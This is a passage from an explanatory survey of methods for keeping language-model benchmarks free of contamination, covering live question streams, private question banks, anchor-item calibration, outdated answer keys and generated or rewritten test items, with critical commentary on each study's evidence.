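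Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the calibration regularly with results from newer models. This can improve difficulty estimates for old items that no model had previously solved, provided the new results can be linked to the old scale. It can't supply harder questions when the best models have solved everything in the bank.

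## Supplying the test with new questions

Organizers have two ways to get questions that a model hasn't seen. They can collect them from a source stream, a dated flow of material such as contest problems, papers or news, and use only what appeared after the model's training cutoff, the date after which the developer says the training data contains nothing. This takes work every month and depends on accurate dates. Or they can build a large private bank of questions and show each model a small part of it. Most of that work comes at the start, but the method depends on people keeping the bank secret.

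### Collecting questions from a stream

A test that draws on a stream runs in a cycle:

1. Choose a source that puts a reliable date on everything it publishes.
2. Collect material from after the training cutoffs of all the models that will take the test.
3. Discard whatever a program can't mark, and prepare answer keys for the rest.
4. Give every model the same items.
5. Publish the items so that outsiders can check the scores, then replace them with newer ones.

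LiveCodeBench tests programming ability with problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The original paper, *LiveCodeBench* (2024), gives quality as a reason for using these sites, since their users have already tried the problems. Each problem is labeled with its contest date, and evaluators score models only on problems from a date range they choose.

systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench*, a reference article, describes how the items get made. Scrapers copy each problem's text, date and difficulty rating. Filters discard problems that rely on an image, need a dialogue with the contest's judging program or accept many different answers, because the benchmark marks a solution by comparing its output with an expected one. AtCoder makes its hidden tests available. Where a site doesn't, a language model writes small programs that produce valid inputs. The first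 year's problems had about 17 tests each. Some bad problems still get through, so the maintainers publish a list of known errors.

| Release | Latest problems | Total problems | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | March 2024 | 400 | |
| v2 | May 2024 | 511 | 111 |
| v3 | July 2024 | 612 | 101 |
| v4 | September 2024 | 713 | 101 |
| v5 | January 2025 | 880 | 167 |
| v6 | April 2025 | 1,055 | 175 |

On July 10, 2026, v6 was still the latest LiveCodeBench release in the official repository, and its newest problems were more than a year old. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, still tests on v6 and calls the benchmark continuously updated. For a model with a training cutoff after April 2025, LiveCodeBench is in effect a static benchmark. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses such models as controls because none of the problems is newer than their training cutoffs.

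A narrow date window also makes a score less precise. A model whose training data ends in January 2025 has only about 175 newer problems to solve. If it solves half of them, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points, so a five-point lead over another model could easily be luck. Evaluators can widen the window to get more problems, but the older ones may be in the model's training data.

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) covers more subjects, with about 1,000 questions across 18 tasks in six categories. Several tasks build both a question and its answer from a recent document. In one, a program adds common misspellings to the abstract of a new scientific paper, and in another, it shuffles the sentences in the plot summary of a new film. The model has to restore the original text. Many of the coding questions come from LiveCodeBench, so LiveBench also depended on that benchmark's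 stream. Other tasks don't use a stream and are either logic puzzles that a program generates or harder versions of tasks from older benchmarks.

White and colleagues planned to replace a sixth of the questions every month, which would renew the whole test in about six months. They choose the oldest tasks to replace, because these are the most likely to have leaked, and the easiest, because these are the closest to saturation. They hold back each month's new questions until the following month, so a sixth of the test is always private. To limit the cost, they keep no more than 50 models on the leaderboard and run them on about 200 questions a month, which requires up to about 10,000 answers.

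The first two updates were a little slower than planned. One added 90 questions without removing any, and the other replaced 132. At 132 a month, replacing every question would take about seven and a half months. A hard task can stay in the test even longer if easier ones are always replaced first.

The later record is patchy. Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, a page in a third-party registry, describes monthly updates but lists April 25, 2025 as the latest release at the time of writing. Aigazine later reported a revision meant to stop developers from tuning models to the public questions. By November 2026 the benchmark had become LiveBench 2.0. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports a November refresh and seven sets of tasks, five of which test agents on work such as coding, browsing and research. Neither the name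 nor the announced schedule guarantees that the questions are new, so anyone who relies on a "live" score should check the date of the newest ones.

Even correct item dates can't rule out contamination if the training cutoff is wrong or incomplete. According to systems-analysis.ru, a published cutoff may describe only one stage of training, while later stages use newer data. Some developers don't give an exact date. A problem may also have circulated privately before its contest. An evaluator outside the company usually can't check any of this and has to rely on what the developer reports.

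### Uncheatable Eval

A stream of new text can also test a model without questions. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) collects newly published text and measures how well a model predicts it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This suits base models, which have finished pretraining but haven't yet been trained to follow instructions.

They express prediction as compression. A program can use a model's probabilities to encode a text, with short codes for tokens that the model considers likely. Ideally, a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 1/4 takes 2 bits and one with a probability of 1/64 takes 6. The compression rate, CR, is the total length of the code as a percentage of the text's ordinary size, at 8 bits per byte:

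CR = 100 × (−Σ log₂ pₜ) / (8 × number of bytes)

For example, "The cat sat" is 11 bytes long and normally takes 88 bits. If a model gives its three tokens probabilities of 1/16, 1/64 and 1/4, the code takes 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 bits, and the compression rate is 13.6%. A better model might give "cat" a probability of 1/16, which would shorten the code to 10 bits and lower the rate to 11.4%. Dividing by the text's original size puts models on the same scale even when they split text into different tokens.

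The July 2026 test had 500 samples in each of 14 categories, including fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, five kinds of scientific paper and five kinds of code or documentation. Tan and colleagues ran 80 models on it. Gemma-4-31B had an average rate of 6.00%, and Falcon-H1-0.5B, about a sixtieth of its size, had 9.88%. A curve based only on the number of parameters accounted for 91.5% of the variation between models.

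The compression rate depends about as much on the kind of text as on the model. Gemma compressed C++ code to 3.16% of its size and English fiction to 9.17%. A later collection with slightly more predictable news or code would improve every model's rate, so rates are comparable only between models tested on the same texts.

Models that compressed scientific papers and code better also tended to score higher on MMLU. The rank correlation between compression rate and MMLU score was −0.884 (95% confidence interval −0.942 to −0.783), which is negative because a lower compression rate is better. The measure therefore tracks something people already care about, but much of the correlation may reflect model size, because the models ranged from under one billion to more than 30 billion parameters and large models beat small ones on almost any test. A correlation among models of about the same size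 would be better evidence that compression can stand in for an exam. MMLU is also a doubtful yardstick, since so many of its items are on the web.

Tan and colleagues warn that a recent publication date doesn't prove that a text was absent from training. Publication dates and training cutoffs may be incomplete, and models may have seen copies of the text. A news story can repeat an earlier agency report, and a new code file can contain a function that has been online for years. The researchers remove near duplicates from their collection, but comparing the samples with one another can't show whether an older copy exists elsewhere. The July texts are public, so the test needs newly collected texts regularly.

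The method also does not measure any skills that a model gains after pretraining. It requires the probability of every token in a given text, so it cannot be used with services that return only answers.

### Drawing from a private bank

Organizers of a private test write or acquire far more questions than they use in one run and store them where web crawlers can't reach them. They draw a new sample for each run, mark the answers themselves and record which questions each developer's systems have received.

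Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMEval-Fair*, tested nearly 60 leading models over 30 months, drawing unseen questions for each run from a bank of 220,000 graduate-level questions. A language model marked the answers and agreed with human experts 90% of the time. The researchers separately ranked the models against one another.

The size of the bank matters because every test exposes some of it. Suppose each test uses 1,000 questions. If the organizers never reuse one, a bank of 220,000 questions lasts for 220 tests, while a bank of 5,000 lasts for five. If they instead draw at random from all 220,000 each time, two tests share only four or five questions on average, but after 60 tests about 24% of them have gone to at least one model.

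Fresh samples also add noise. If two equally good models each answer a different set of 1,000 questions and get about 70% right, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about two points, so a gap of four points could be due to chance. Giving both models the same questions would reduce that noise, but it would also mean showing those questions more often.

Zhang and colleagues report that performance on memorized knowledge reached a ceiling, and that their study exposed vulnerabilities to contamination that static benchmarks couldn't detect. The ceiling would be hard to see on a public test, where leaked answers can keep pushing scores up after knowledge has stopped improving. Rankings were also stable across the study's samples, which is good evidence that chance in the selection of questions didn't decide the order. Stable rankings wouldn't reveal a bias shared by the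 whole question bank, though, or a consistent preference in the automatic marker.

Outsiders have to take more on trust with a private bank than with a stream because they can't inspect the questions. A faulty answer key can survive for years if only its owners see it. Researchers could study the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its tasks were public. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues object that private tests make independent verification harder. A private bank can also leak without a break-in, because each test sends questions to the developer's servers unless the evaluator runs the model on its own machines. The evaluator must then trust the developer not to train on them. Models can also saturate a private test.

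### Comparing scores when the questions change

OpenAI's o1-preview led the 2024 version of LiveBench with 64.7%, and Gemini 4 Neon led in November 2026 with 87.4%. The two models did different tasks, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure two years of progress.

The simplest safeguard is a version number on every score. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of Australian clinical policy, had six releases between July and October 2026, two of which changed how it scored certain items. Under its rules, a score can be compared only with scores from the same version, or from a later version that only added models. This prevents misleading comparisons but limits which models can be compared. To compare an old model with a new one across versions, someone has to run the old model again, and its developer may have withdrawn it.

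Organizers can use anchor items to connect the versions without rerunning old models. Anchor items are questions that stay in the test while others are added or removed. Because models from different periods have answered the same anchors, the organizers can place all the models on one ability scale.

The organizers then have to place new questions on that scale without shifting it. Suppose the anchors put a group of models at an ability of 1.0, and half of the group solves a new question. That question's difficulty is then also 1.0. If the organizers instead recalibrated everything after many stronger models had arrived, and again set the average ability to 0, the same group might get an ability of 0.2 even though its models hadn't changed. Older scores couldn't be compared with new ones until someone converted them.

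Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, avoid this with fixed parameter calibration, a method from human testing. They allow each model several abilities and use the formula

P = logistic(a · θ + d)

Here θ is a list of abilities, a is a matching list of discriminations, and d sets how easy the item is. With a single ability, d equals −ab, and the formula is the two-parameter model from the previous section.

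The procedure first estimates each item's parameters from a group of reference models' answers to the first dataset. A program groups items with similar parameters and keeps the most typical one from each group as an anchor. When a new dataset arrives, the program estimates the new items' parameters but leaves those of the old anchors unchanged. It then adds anchors from the new dataset. A later model answers only the accumulated anchors, and the program uses the model's estimated abilities to predict its score on every full dataset.

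Habba and colleagues tried this on two collections, one with six datasets and 395 models and the other with the 57 subjects of MMLU and 428 models. They added the datasets one at a time in random order. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions differed from the full scores by two to three percentage points on average, and the errors didn't build up as the collection grew. Recalibrating everything at each step was no more accurate and took more work each time.

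The gain over a random sample is modest. On the six-dataset collection, rankings predicted from 100 anchors had a correlation of 0.94 with the full rankings, against 0.91 for 100 random questions. On MMLU, random sampling did as well as anchors with 100 questions per subject and very slightly better with 50. The main advantage of fixed anchors is therefore the shared scale, which a random sample from each dataset doesn't provide. An error of two or three points is too large to separate the leading models, which often differ by less.

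Errors rose substantially when the researchers chose the items with the highest discrimination as anchors instead of a typical item from each group, because those anchors came from a narrow part of the range. On the six-dataset collection, the method also needed about 100 reference models to become reliable. A small organization with a new benchmark may not be able to run that many.

Anchors can also help when a model is too capable for the existing bank to measure. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a test that starts with a bank of anchors and makes new items only if the model's ability falls outside the bank's range. The test searches for prompts on which the model succeeds about half the time, then uses a panel of reference models' answers to place those prompts on the existing scale. The new items extend the scale past its old maximum.

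Anchors have more time to leak than any other item because they have to stay the same. Suppose a group of reference models has an ability of 1.0, but leaked anchors make it look like 1.5. If half the group solves a new item, the calibration will record that item's difficulty as 1.5. A model that never saw the anchors and has an ability of 1.0 will also solve half of such items, so a test built from them will rate it at 1.5. The error remains even after the organizers retire the leaked anchors. Organizers should keep anchors private, add replacements before the old ones have to be retired, and check whether any anchor has suddenly become easier for new models than other items of similar difficulty.

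### When the right answer changes

The recorded answer to an old question can become outdated even if the question hasn't leaked. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, give the example of a question about the world's most populous country. The answer key of SelfAware, a 2023 benchmark, lists China, so a model that gives the current answer, India, is marked wrong.

The researchers identified the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks and looked up the current answers online. As of July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers differed from the current ones. GPT-4o-mini lost marks on 17% to 24% of these questions for giving the up-to-date answer. These percentages cover only the time-sensitive questions, so the outdated share of each full benchmark is smaller.

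These figures are also rough. Jiang and colleagues used language models to find the current answers, and when people checked 105 of them, about one in ten didn't match the evidence. The 64% figure for BoolQ deserves particular caution because BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions, so random guesses would match its answer key about half the time. BoolQ also gives the model passages to read, and an old passage may support an answer that is correct for a reading test but out of date.

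The easiest remedy is to put a date in the question. "Which country had the most people in 2020?" has an answer that won't change. If a question has to be about the present, someone must review the answer key. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) introduces KNOWS, a benchmark for AI agents that gather information online. The paper lists 23 web addresses and 20 tasks that the KNOWS team has promised to check by hand at regular intervals. It also commits the team to archiving every earlier version of the benchmark so that people can still interpret old results.

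It helps to keep the models' full answers as well as their scores. When the AusClinBench maintainers updated the answer key for a question on acute rheumatic fever to match the current guideline, they rescored the stored answers without rerunning any of the 28 models.

For some questions, a program can work out the answer at the time of the test. Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks*, give the example of a request for last week's audience sizes. A stored answer would soon be wrong, so they store a short Python function that queries the same live data as the model being tested. A language model then breaks the function's answer and the tested model's answer into single facts and compares them.

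In a trial with 53 comparable cases, verdicts based on this method agreed with human experts better than verdicts based on a written answer key. Agreement rose from 0.331 to 0.427, which is still only moderate on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and guessing scores about 0. The automatic marker passed every response that the experts passed, but the experts passed only 57% of the responses it passed. The cases asked the model to identify a goal and find suitable datasets, so they didn't directly test figures that change from week to week.

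Tasks that run software need even more upkeep. A team that budgets only for writing questions will soon have a test that marks good answers wrong. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) examines Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on work at the command line. A review that combined user reports, AI agents and human maintainers found issues in about a third of the benchmark. The causes included the software environment, tests that didn't match the instructions, and tasks that had drifted since their creation. The maintainers published a repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1.

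### Releasing questions that models can't learn from

In a position paper for the 2026 ICML conference, Al-Lawati and colleagues argue for publishing a fixed dataset in a form that a model can answer but can't usefully train on. They point out that constantly replacing questions takes a lot of effort and makes long-term progress hard to follow because the test keeps changing.

The proposal has three requirements. Nobody should be able to recover the original text with reasonable effort. A model should give about the same answers to the protected questions as to the originals. And people should be able to convert the protected questions for use with other models.

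The method relies on the fact that a language model needs the actual tokens of a question to train on it, but not to write an answer. In training, the model learns by predicting each token from the ones before. When it answers a question, it first turns the tokens into numbers and stores some of them, called keys and values, for each token at each layer. It can then write its answer from those stored numbers. Al-Lawati and colleagues would run each question through a widely used model and publish the keys and values, the last token's internal state just before the final layer, and the correct answer in plain text. An evaluator would translate the numbers into the format of the model under test, and that model would answer without receiving the words of the question.

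If this worked, it would have advantages over replacing the questions. Everyone could use the same ones for years, outsiders could run the test themselves, and no one would have to write new questions every month. A promise to keep replacing questions can easily lapse, as LiveCodeBench's did.

But the first requirement looks very hard to meet with this method. In a standard language model, the first layer computes a token's keys and values from that token and its position alone. Anyone with the model's weights could compute them for every token in its vocabulary and compare the results with the published numbers to recover the question token by token. Leaving out the first layer's keys and values would block this, but the model needs them to write its answer. Keeping the weights secret isn't an easy solution either, because the translation that Al-Lawati and colleagues describe uses both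 models' weights.

Translation also makes a low score hard to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or may have received a poor translation. The evidence that translation is possible comes largely from related work, such as experiments that join the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another with little loss. A benchmark that ranks models a point or two apart needs much closer agreement than those experiments show. It could also be unfair to models built differently from the one that encoded the questions.

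Protecting a test's questions also cannot undo earlier exposure. If a question came from a public website, encoding it does not remove the website's copy. Protected questions would still become too easy as models improved, and their answers would still go out of date.

For now, replacing questions is the better choice for most of a test, as long as someone keeps paying for it. The protected format would be most valuable for anchor items, which must stay the same to be useful. Until someone shows that the format resists the first-layer lookup, anchor items are safer in a private bank.

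## Generating questions from existing material

Organizers can make new questions from seed data, the questions and documents that already exist, instead of collecting them. They can reword a question, change its values, or rewrite a program to look different but do the same thing. They can also build questions by rule from a template or a graph of facts, or have a language model interview the model under test. The methods differ most in where the right answer comes from. Code can compute it in some cases, but in others the organizers must trust the old answer key or the model that wrote the new question.

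### Rewording questions and changing values

Changing values works well for arithmetic. For example, a program can replace "How many pencils are in 12 boxes of 8?" with "How many pencils are in 15 boxes of 6?" The answer changes from 96 to 90, so having memorized "96" doesn't help.

Rewording a question keeps the old answer, so it works only if the new question means the same thing. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this failing. One question in TruthfulQA asks at what age you can vote. An automatic rewording added background about citizens' right to take part in elections. It also limited the question to the minimum voting age in the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

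Other methods keep only the topic of the original question. For example, a school science item asks for the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide, and the new version asks how those products compare with those of other acid-base neutralizations. The new question is much harder, and the language model that wrote it also provides the answer.

### Rewriting programs

Code is easier to change safely, because running the new program shows whether it still gives the same result. *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (Guan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on programs before and after five kinds of rewriting. In CRUXEval, one of the benchmarks used, a model must predict what a short Python function will return. In one item, the function takes three lists, clears the second, adds it to the third and returns the first. GPT-4o mini answered correctly. When the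 researchers renamed the variable `lists` to `var1` and changed nothing else, it answered 395, only the first number in the correct list.

That item is more extreme than the overall results. The table shows the ten models' average drop on CRUXEval and a BLEU score, which measures how much wording two texts share on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Change | Before | After | BLEU | Average fall (points) |
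|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename variables in order | `lst` | `var1` | 43 | 5 |
| Rename variables at random | `lst` | `QxL` | 41 | 4 |
| Turn a constant into a calculation | `lst[i] = 5` | `lst[i] = 7 - 2` | 70 | 16 |
| Change the type of loop | `for i in range(length)` | `while i < length` | 44 | 5 |
| Add a condition that is always true | `if i == 3` | `if i == 3 and ((8 > 6) or (8 < 6))` | 56 | 2 |

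Even the average drops from renaming are misleadingly high, because most of the fall comes from three StarCoder2 models that were not trained to follow instructions. The other seven models lost only one to two points when the variables were renamed `var1`, `var2` and so on.

Writing 5 as 7 − 2 changed the least text but lowered scores by far the most. If the models had relied mainly on memorized text, renaming should have lowered scores most, since it changed the most text. Replacing 5 with 7 − 2 also gives the model extra arithmetic, which probably explains much of the drop. That explanation works less well for CodeNet, where the task is to translate a program into another language and the same change lowered scores by 17 points.

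The comparison is also flawed because the new scores cover only the functions that the researchers could rewrite, while the original score covers all 800 functions in CRUXEval. Only 306 contain a loop that the researchers could change, and only 455 contain a suitable constant. If functions with loops were harder to begin with, scores would fall even if the rewriting had no effect. Scoring the same functions before and after rewriting would fix this.

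Single changes barely affected the models' ranking, but combinations of changes reordered it. On the original CodeNet, the Qwen2.5-Coder models ranked in order of size, with the 32B model scoring 92.7%, the 14B model 86.3% and the 7B model 84.1%. One combination put 14B ahead of 32B, and another completely reversed the order. Guan and colleagues suggest that contamination may have distorted the original ranking.

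The evidence for that is weak. In the first combination, 14B led by 58.9% to 58.2%. All ten models' scores are multiples of 1/280, which suggests 56 programs with five attempts each, so the lead was two answers. In the second, 7B beat 32B by ten points, but the test appears to have had 93 programs, so the gap could still be due to chance.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that rewriting test items keeps memorization from raising scores, at least for one model. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on CRUXEval itself for 20 passes, and its score on the original items roughly tripled. When they changed the items' loops, constants and variable names together, the training made almost no difference to its score. The experiment doesn't show that the ten models in the main study had memorized anything.

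### Building questions by rule

Rule-based methods don't need an old question. *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses two human-written programs for each of 36 puzzles. One generates a grid and the other computes the correct result. For example, a puzzle whose rule is to move a shape three cells to the right can become one whose rule is to move it 20 cells. Since a program computes the answers, a language model can't introduce mistakes into the answer key, but a bug in that program could affect every version of the puzzle.

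Factual questions need a source of facts instead. *From Guidelines to Guarantees* (Lundin, Nakakana and Chabot-Couture, 2025) uses an 80-page World Health Organization handbook on childhood illness. A doctor turned the handbook into a knowledge graph by hand because automatic tools couldn't follow its flowcharts. The graph is a network of more than 200 symptoms, conditions, treatments and other facts, with more than 300 links between them.

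One link connects "Very Severe Disease" to a first dose of intramuscular antibiotics. A program can use this link to generate a question about which treatment a 21-month-old child with Very Severe Disease should get. Another run might generate a question about a three-year-old, with different wording and different wrong options. The program has four templates for each type of question, and it picks wrong options that suit the child's age group.

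Lundin and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of leakage. In surface-form contamination, the wording of a question has appeared in the training data, so changing the template, age and options helps. In relationship-level contamination, the model has learned the relationship itself, perhaps from the handbook, so it can answer however the question is worded. The researchers suggest generating questions from guidelines revised after the model was trained.

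Whether the second kind is a problem depends on the purpose of the test. A clinic that wants a model to know which treatment goes with which condition has little reason to care whether the model learned this from the handbook. But when the score is supposed to show that the model can work with guidelines it has never seen, learning from the handbook is a serious problem.

The researchers tested five models on 432 generated questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 got 72% right, o4-mini 71%, GPT-OSS-20B 61% and MedGemma-4B 51%. All five did best at identifying a condition from a symptom. Wording made a difference too. On one template about follow-up visits, accuracy ranged from 14% to 57%. But the test had only 29 follow-up questions. If each of the four templates had about seven, that range is one to four right answers.

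A model can also learn a generator's patterns without seeing any of the test items. *BeyondBench* (2025) generates reasoning problems from a random seed, with more than 10¹⁵ possible problems. It reports that training Qwen2.5-7B on problems from one seed raised its score on another seed's problems from 36.1% to 57.4%. Training the same model on the test items of MATH, a fixed mathematics benchmark, raised its score there from 52.4% to 97.8%. New seeds clearly limit how much training inflates scores, and some of the 21-point gain may be real skill, but a developer who trains on a public generator will still have an advantage over one who doesn't.

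### LogiHard

Rules can set a question's difficulty as well as its content. *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) presents LogiHard, which turns ordinary exam questions into harder logic questions for an adaptive test.

Suppose the original question has four options, I to IV, and the answer is I. LogiHard keeps the options as statements and writes new options about them, such as "I or III is true", "II is not true" and "only III is true". The model must select every correct option, here the first two. The easiest level uses only options like "only III is true". The next level adds "or", the hard level adds "not", and the expert level adds "neither...nor".

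The adaptive test uses Fisher information to choose items, as in the testing loop described earlier, and stops when the standard error falls to 0.3 or after 60 items. Liu and colleagues report that it typically needed 12 to 22 items. The test chose only from 539 items that they had generated beforehand.

The precision is uncertain because the item values didn't come from earlier models' answers. A formula set each item's difficulty from features of one model's written reasoning, such as its length and how often it changed direction. Discrimination depended only on the item's level, rising from 0.8 to 2.0. If those values are wrong, a reported standard error of 0.3 could be wrong too.

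Twelve models scored between 78.5% and 83% on the full set of original questions. In the adaptive test, they scored 52% to 74% on hard original questions and 5% to 38% on the transformed ones. The scores of thirty graduate-level volunteers fell only from 84% to 79.5%.

Much of the models' drop in accuracy seems to come from the new answer format. They got 31.2% of the transformed questions right when one option was correct, but only 12.4% when two or more were. Liu and colleagues examined 408 failures and found that in 89.9% of them, the model didn't turn its judgments about the statements into a complete set of options. Only 21.1% involved misunderstanding the logic, and some involved both problems. Failing to complete the set is a real weakness, but it isn't evidence that the models had memorized the original questions.

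LogiHard may not do much to stop memorization. Liu and colleagues argue that a model that has memorized the original answer can still only guess, but this assumes the model can't apply simple logic to what it remembers. A model that remembers the answer was option I can work out that "I or III is true" is correct without reading the passage.

The conversion can also create wrong answers. In many logic exams, the right option follows from the passage, but a wrong option may be one the passage leaves open. LogiHard treats every wrong option as false, so it would mark "II is not true" as correct even if the passage doesn't settle whether II is true. An automated proof check won't find this mistake if it makes the same assumption. The high human score suggests that most items make sense to people, though the volunteers answered the same 30 questions in both formats and may have remembered some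 answers.

### A model as interviewer

An interviewer model writes its next question after seeing how the tested model answered the last one. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeAgent*, describe a system that works like this:

1. Give the model three questions from an existing benchmark and mark the answers.
2. Find the main subjects of those questions, such as diseases, and look up related passages in a collection of background texts.
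3. Have GPT-4.1 write a new question from the passages, at an easy, medium or hard level.
4. Mark the answer, choose the next level and repeat for up to three rounds.

A correct answer earns 1 point if the question is easy, 1.5 if it is medium or has no label, and 2 if it is hard. The next question is easy if the average score per question so far is 0.5 or less, medium if it is above 0.5 and up to 1, and hard if it is above 1. Suppose a model gets two of the first three unlabeled questions right. Its average is 3/3 = 1, so it gets a medium question. If it answers correctly, the average rises to 4.5/4 = 1.125 and the next question is hard. If it gets that one wrong, the average falls to 4.5/5 = 0.9 and the next question is medium again.

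In one example, the model GLM4-Flash wrongly answered a medical exam question about peritonitis after a closed abdominal injury. JudgeAgent looked up related conditions and wrote follow-up questions about them. The model kept failing when a question combined closed abdominal injury with injury to the duodenum, part of the small intestine. The follow-up questions located the gap more precisely than the original wrong answer could have.

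To test whether the follow-up questions resist contamination, Shi and colleagues trained three models on the original questions from two benchmarks, MedQA (medical exam questions) and MultiHop-RAG (questions about news articles). They asked each question five times and counted it as correct if the model answered correctly at least three times. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost from the training.

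| Benchmark | Model | Original questions | Generated, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Llama 3 8B | +20.3 | −4.4 | −1.9 | −4.4 |
| | Mistral 7B | +4.8 | −6.2 | −6.8 | −5.0 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | +8.3 | 0.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| MultiHop-RAG | Llama 3 8B | +39.7 | +1.3 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| | Mistral 7B | +32.7 | −5.0 | −6.0 | −4.6 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | +42.6 | +6.0 | +3.9 | +3.3 |

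Memorizing the original answers helped little with the generated questions. The largest gain on these was Qwen's six points on the news questions, compared with 43 on the originals.

But the generated questions differed from the originals in more than whether a model could have memorized them. Before any extra training, Qwen scored 46% on the original news questions and about 21% on the generated ones, so the new questions were harder, or at least very different. The adaptive rule could also hide an advantage of the trained models. If each model got follow-ups based on its own answers, the trained models would have faced harder questions because they had done better on the originals. A fairer comparison would give each model the same generated questions before and after the extra training.

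An interviewer can also keep raising the difficulty until the model fails. *MACEval* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on tasks whose difficulty can be adjusted, for example by changing the length of a string. Each level has ten questions, and the score is the area under the curve of accuracy against difficulty. A separate supervisor model checks for repeated or unsuitable questions. This kind of test has no fixed maximum score, which helps prevent saturation. GPT-4o interviewed all the text models, including itself, so its own result needs checking with a different interviewer.

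### Lost memorization or harder questions?

A model may score lower on new versions of old questions because it memorized the old ones, or because the new ones are harder or have wrong reference answers. The lower score alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

*RIDE* (2025) uses item response theory to make mathematics problems harder, and even GPT-5's score falls. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 16.67% to 3.33% on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, which *RIDE* reports as an 80% drop. The 2024 AIME had 30 problems, so the model went from five right answers to one. It may have memorized some of the originals, but it would probably have scored lower on harder problems anyway.

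The control is a clean model, one that hasn't seen the original questions, tested on both versions. Suppose a suspect model falls from 80% to 62%, and a clean model of similar ability falls from 70% to 60%. The new questions seem to be about ten points harder, so memorization could account for the other eight points of the suspect model's fall. Without the clean model, all 18 points might look like evidence of memorization. If the clean model also falls by 18 points, there is no sign of memorization.

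Sun and colleagues applied this control by testing the same models before and after contamination. They started with ten models that had passed three contamination checks, then trained each on the test questions. They tried 20 kinds of rewriting across five benchmarks and compared results question by question, because a model can get the same average score on two tests while answering different questions correctly.

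They measured two things. Fidelity is the share of questions on which the clean model has the same result, right or wrong, before and after rewriting. Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which the clean and contaminated versions of a model have the same result. With H for the share of results that differ,

Fidelity = 1 − H(clean model on old questions, clean model on new questions)

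Resistance = 1 − H(clean model on new questions, contaminated model on new questions)

Here are some of their results for MMLU, after mild contamination:

| Change | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Translate into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 |
| Combine six changes to the question and options | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| Write a new question about related facts | 0.655 | 0.971 |

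Light rewriting kept the test much the same but gave almost no protection against contamination. None of the rewording methods meant to preserve meaning significantly improved resistance on all the benchmarks where it applied. New questions gave good protection, but the clean model's result changed on about a third of them. The new questions may still be good, but they form a different test that needs its own difficulty estimates and answer checks.

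Outside evaluators rarely have a clean copy of a commercial model. They can instead apply the same changes to questions newer than the model's training data. The study of disguised code projects did this to rule out that its changes had made the tasks harder. Rewriting can also remove post-cutoff decay, the drop in scores on questions dated after the training cutoff, so evaluators should keep the original questions to measure it.

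### Checking answers and generators

Computing an answer is the most reliable way to check it, but a model can still get the right answer for the wrong reason. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and tests whether a model can work out the new ones from examples. In 19.8% of its questions, the new rule gave the same answer as ordinary arithmetic. Qwen2.5-72B scored 19.8% without examples, and its score fell to zero when the researchers removed those questions. A generator should discard any question that a model can get right by ignoring the new rules.

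Multiple-choice items also need a check that only one option is right. One question from the clinical-guideline graph asks what a child with convulsions most likely has. The keyed answer is "Very Severe Disease", but another option is "Severe Pneumonia or Very Severe Disease", which must also be true if the keyed answer is. The doctor who built the graph also reviewed all 432 questions, and the researchers acknowledge that other clinicians still need to check them.

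To check difficulty, organizers can give both versions of a question to several clean models and see whether more of them fail the new one. For an adaptive test, the safest approach is to calibrate the generated items like any others, because a label such as "hard" in the instructions to a question writer is only a guess at their difficulty.

A language model that writes test questions may also score too high on them. Yuan, Li and colleagues (*Silencer*, 2025) had seven models write tests and then take all of them. They divided each model's score by the group average and compared this ratio with the model's ratio on a test that people wrote. On average, a model's ratio was 0.103 higher on its own mathematics test, which would be about six percentage points if the group averaged 60%. The ratio was 0.058 higher on language-understanding tests.

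Wrong answers in the answer key caused most of this bias, 67% in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake when it writes the key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test, and is marked correct. Familiar topics and wording explained the rest. Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias to near zero by having the models share topics, reword one another's questions and check one another's answers. They also gave more weight to tests whose results agreed with the combined test. The average correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method can't catch mistakes that all the models share.

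The bias grows when the same model also marks the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write translation tests, mostly in languages with little training text. Each model ranked itself first when it both wrote and marked the test. To separate the two sources of bias, the researchers kept the questions but used an independent program to mark the translations. Claude had ranked 0.55 of a place higher on its own test than on the other models' tests, and this advantage fell to 0.09. GPT-4.1's advantage fell only from 0.29 to 0.24, so most of its bias came from the questions.

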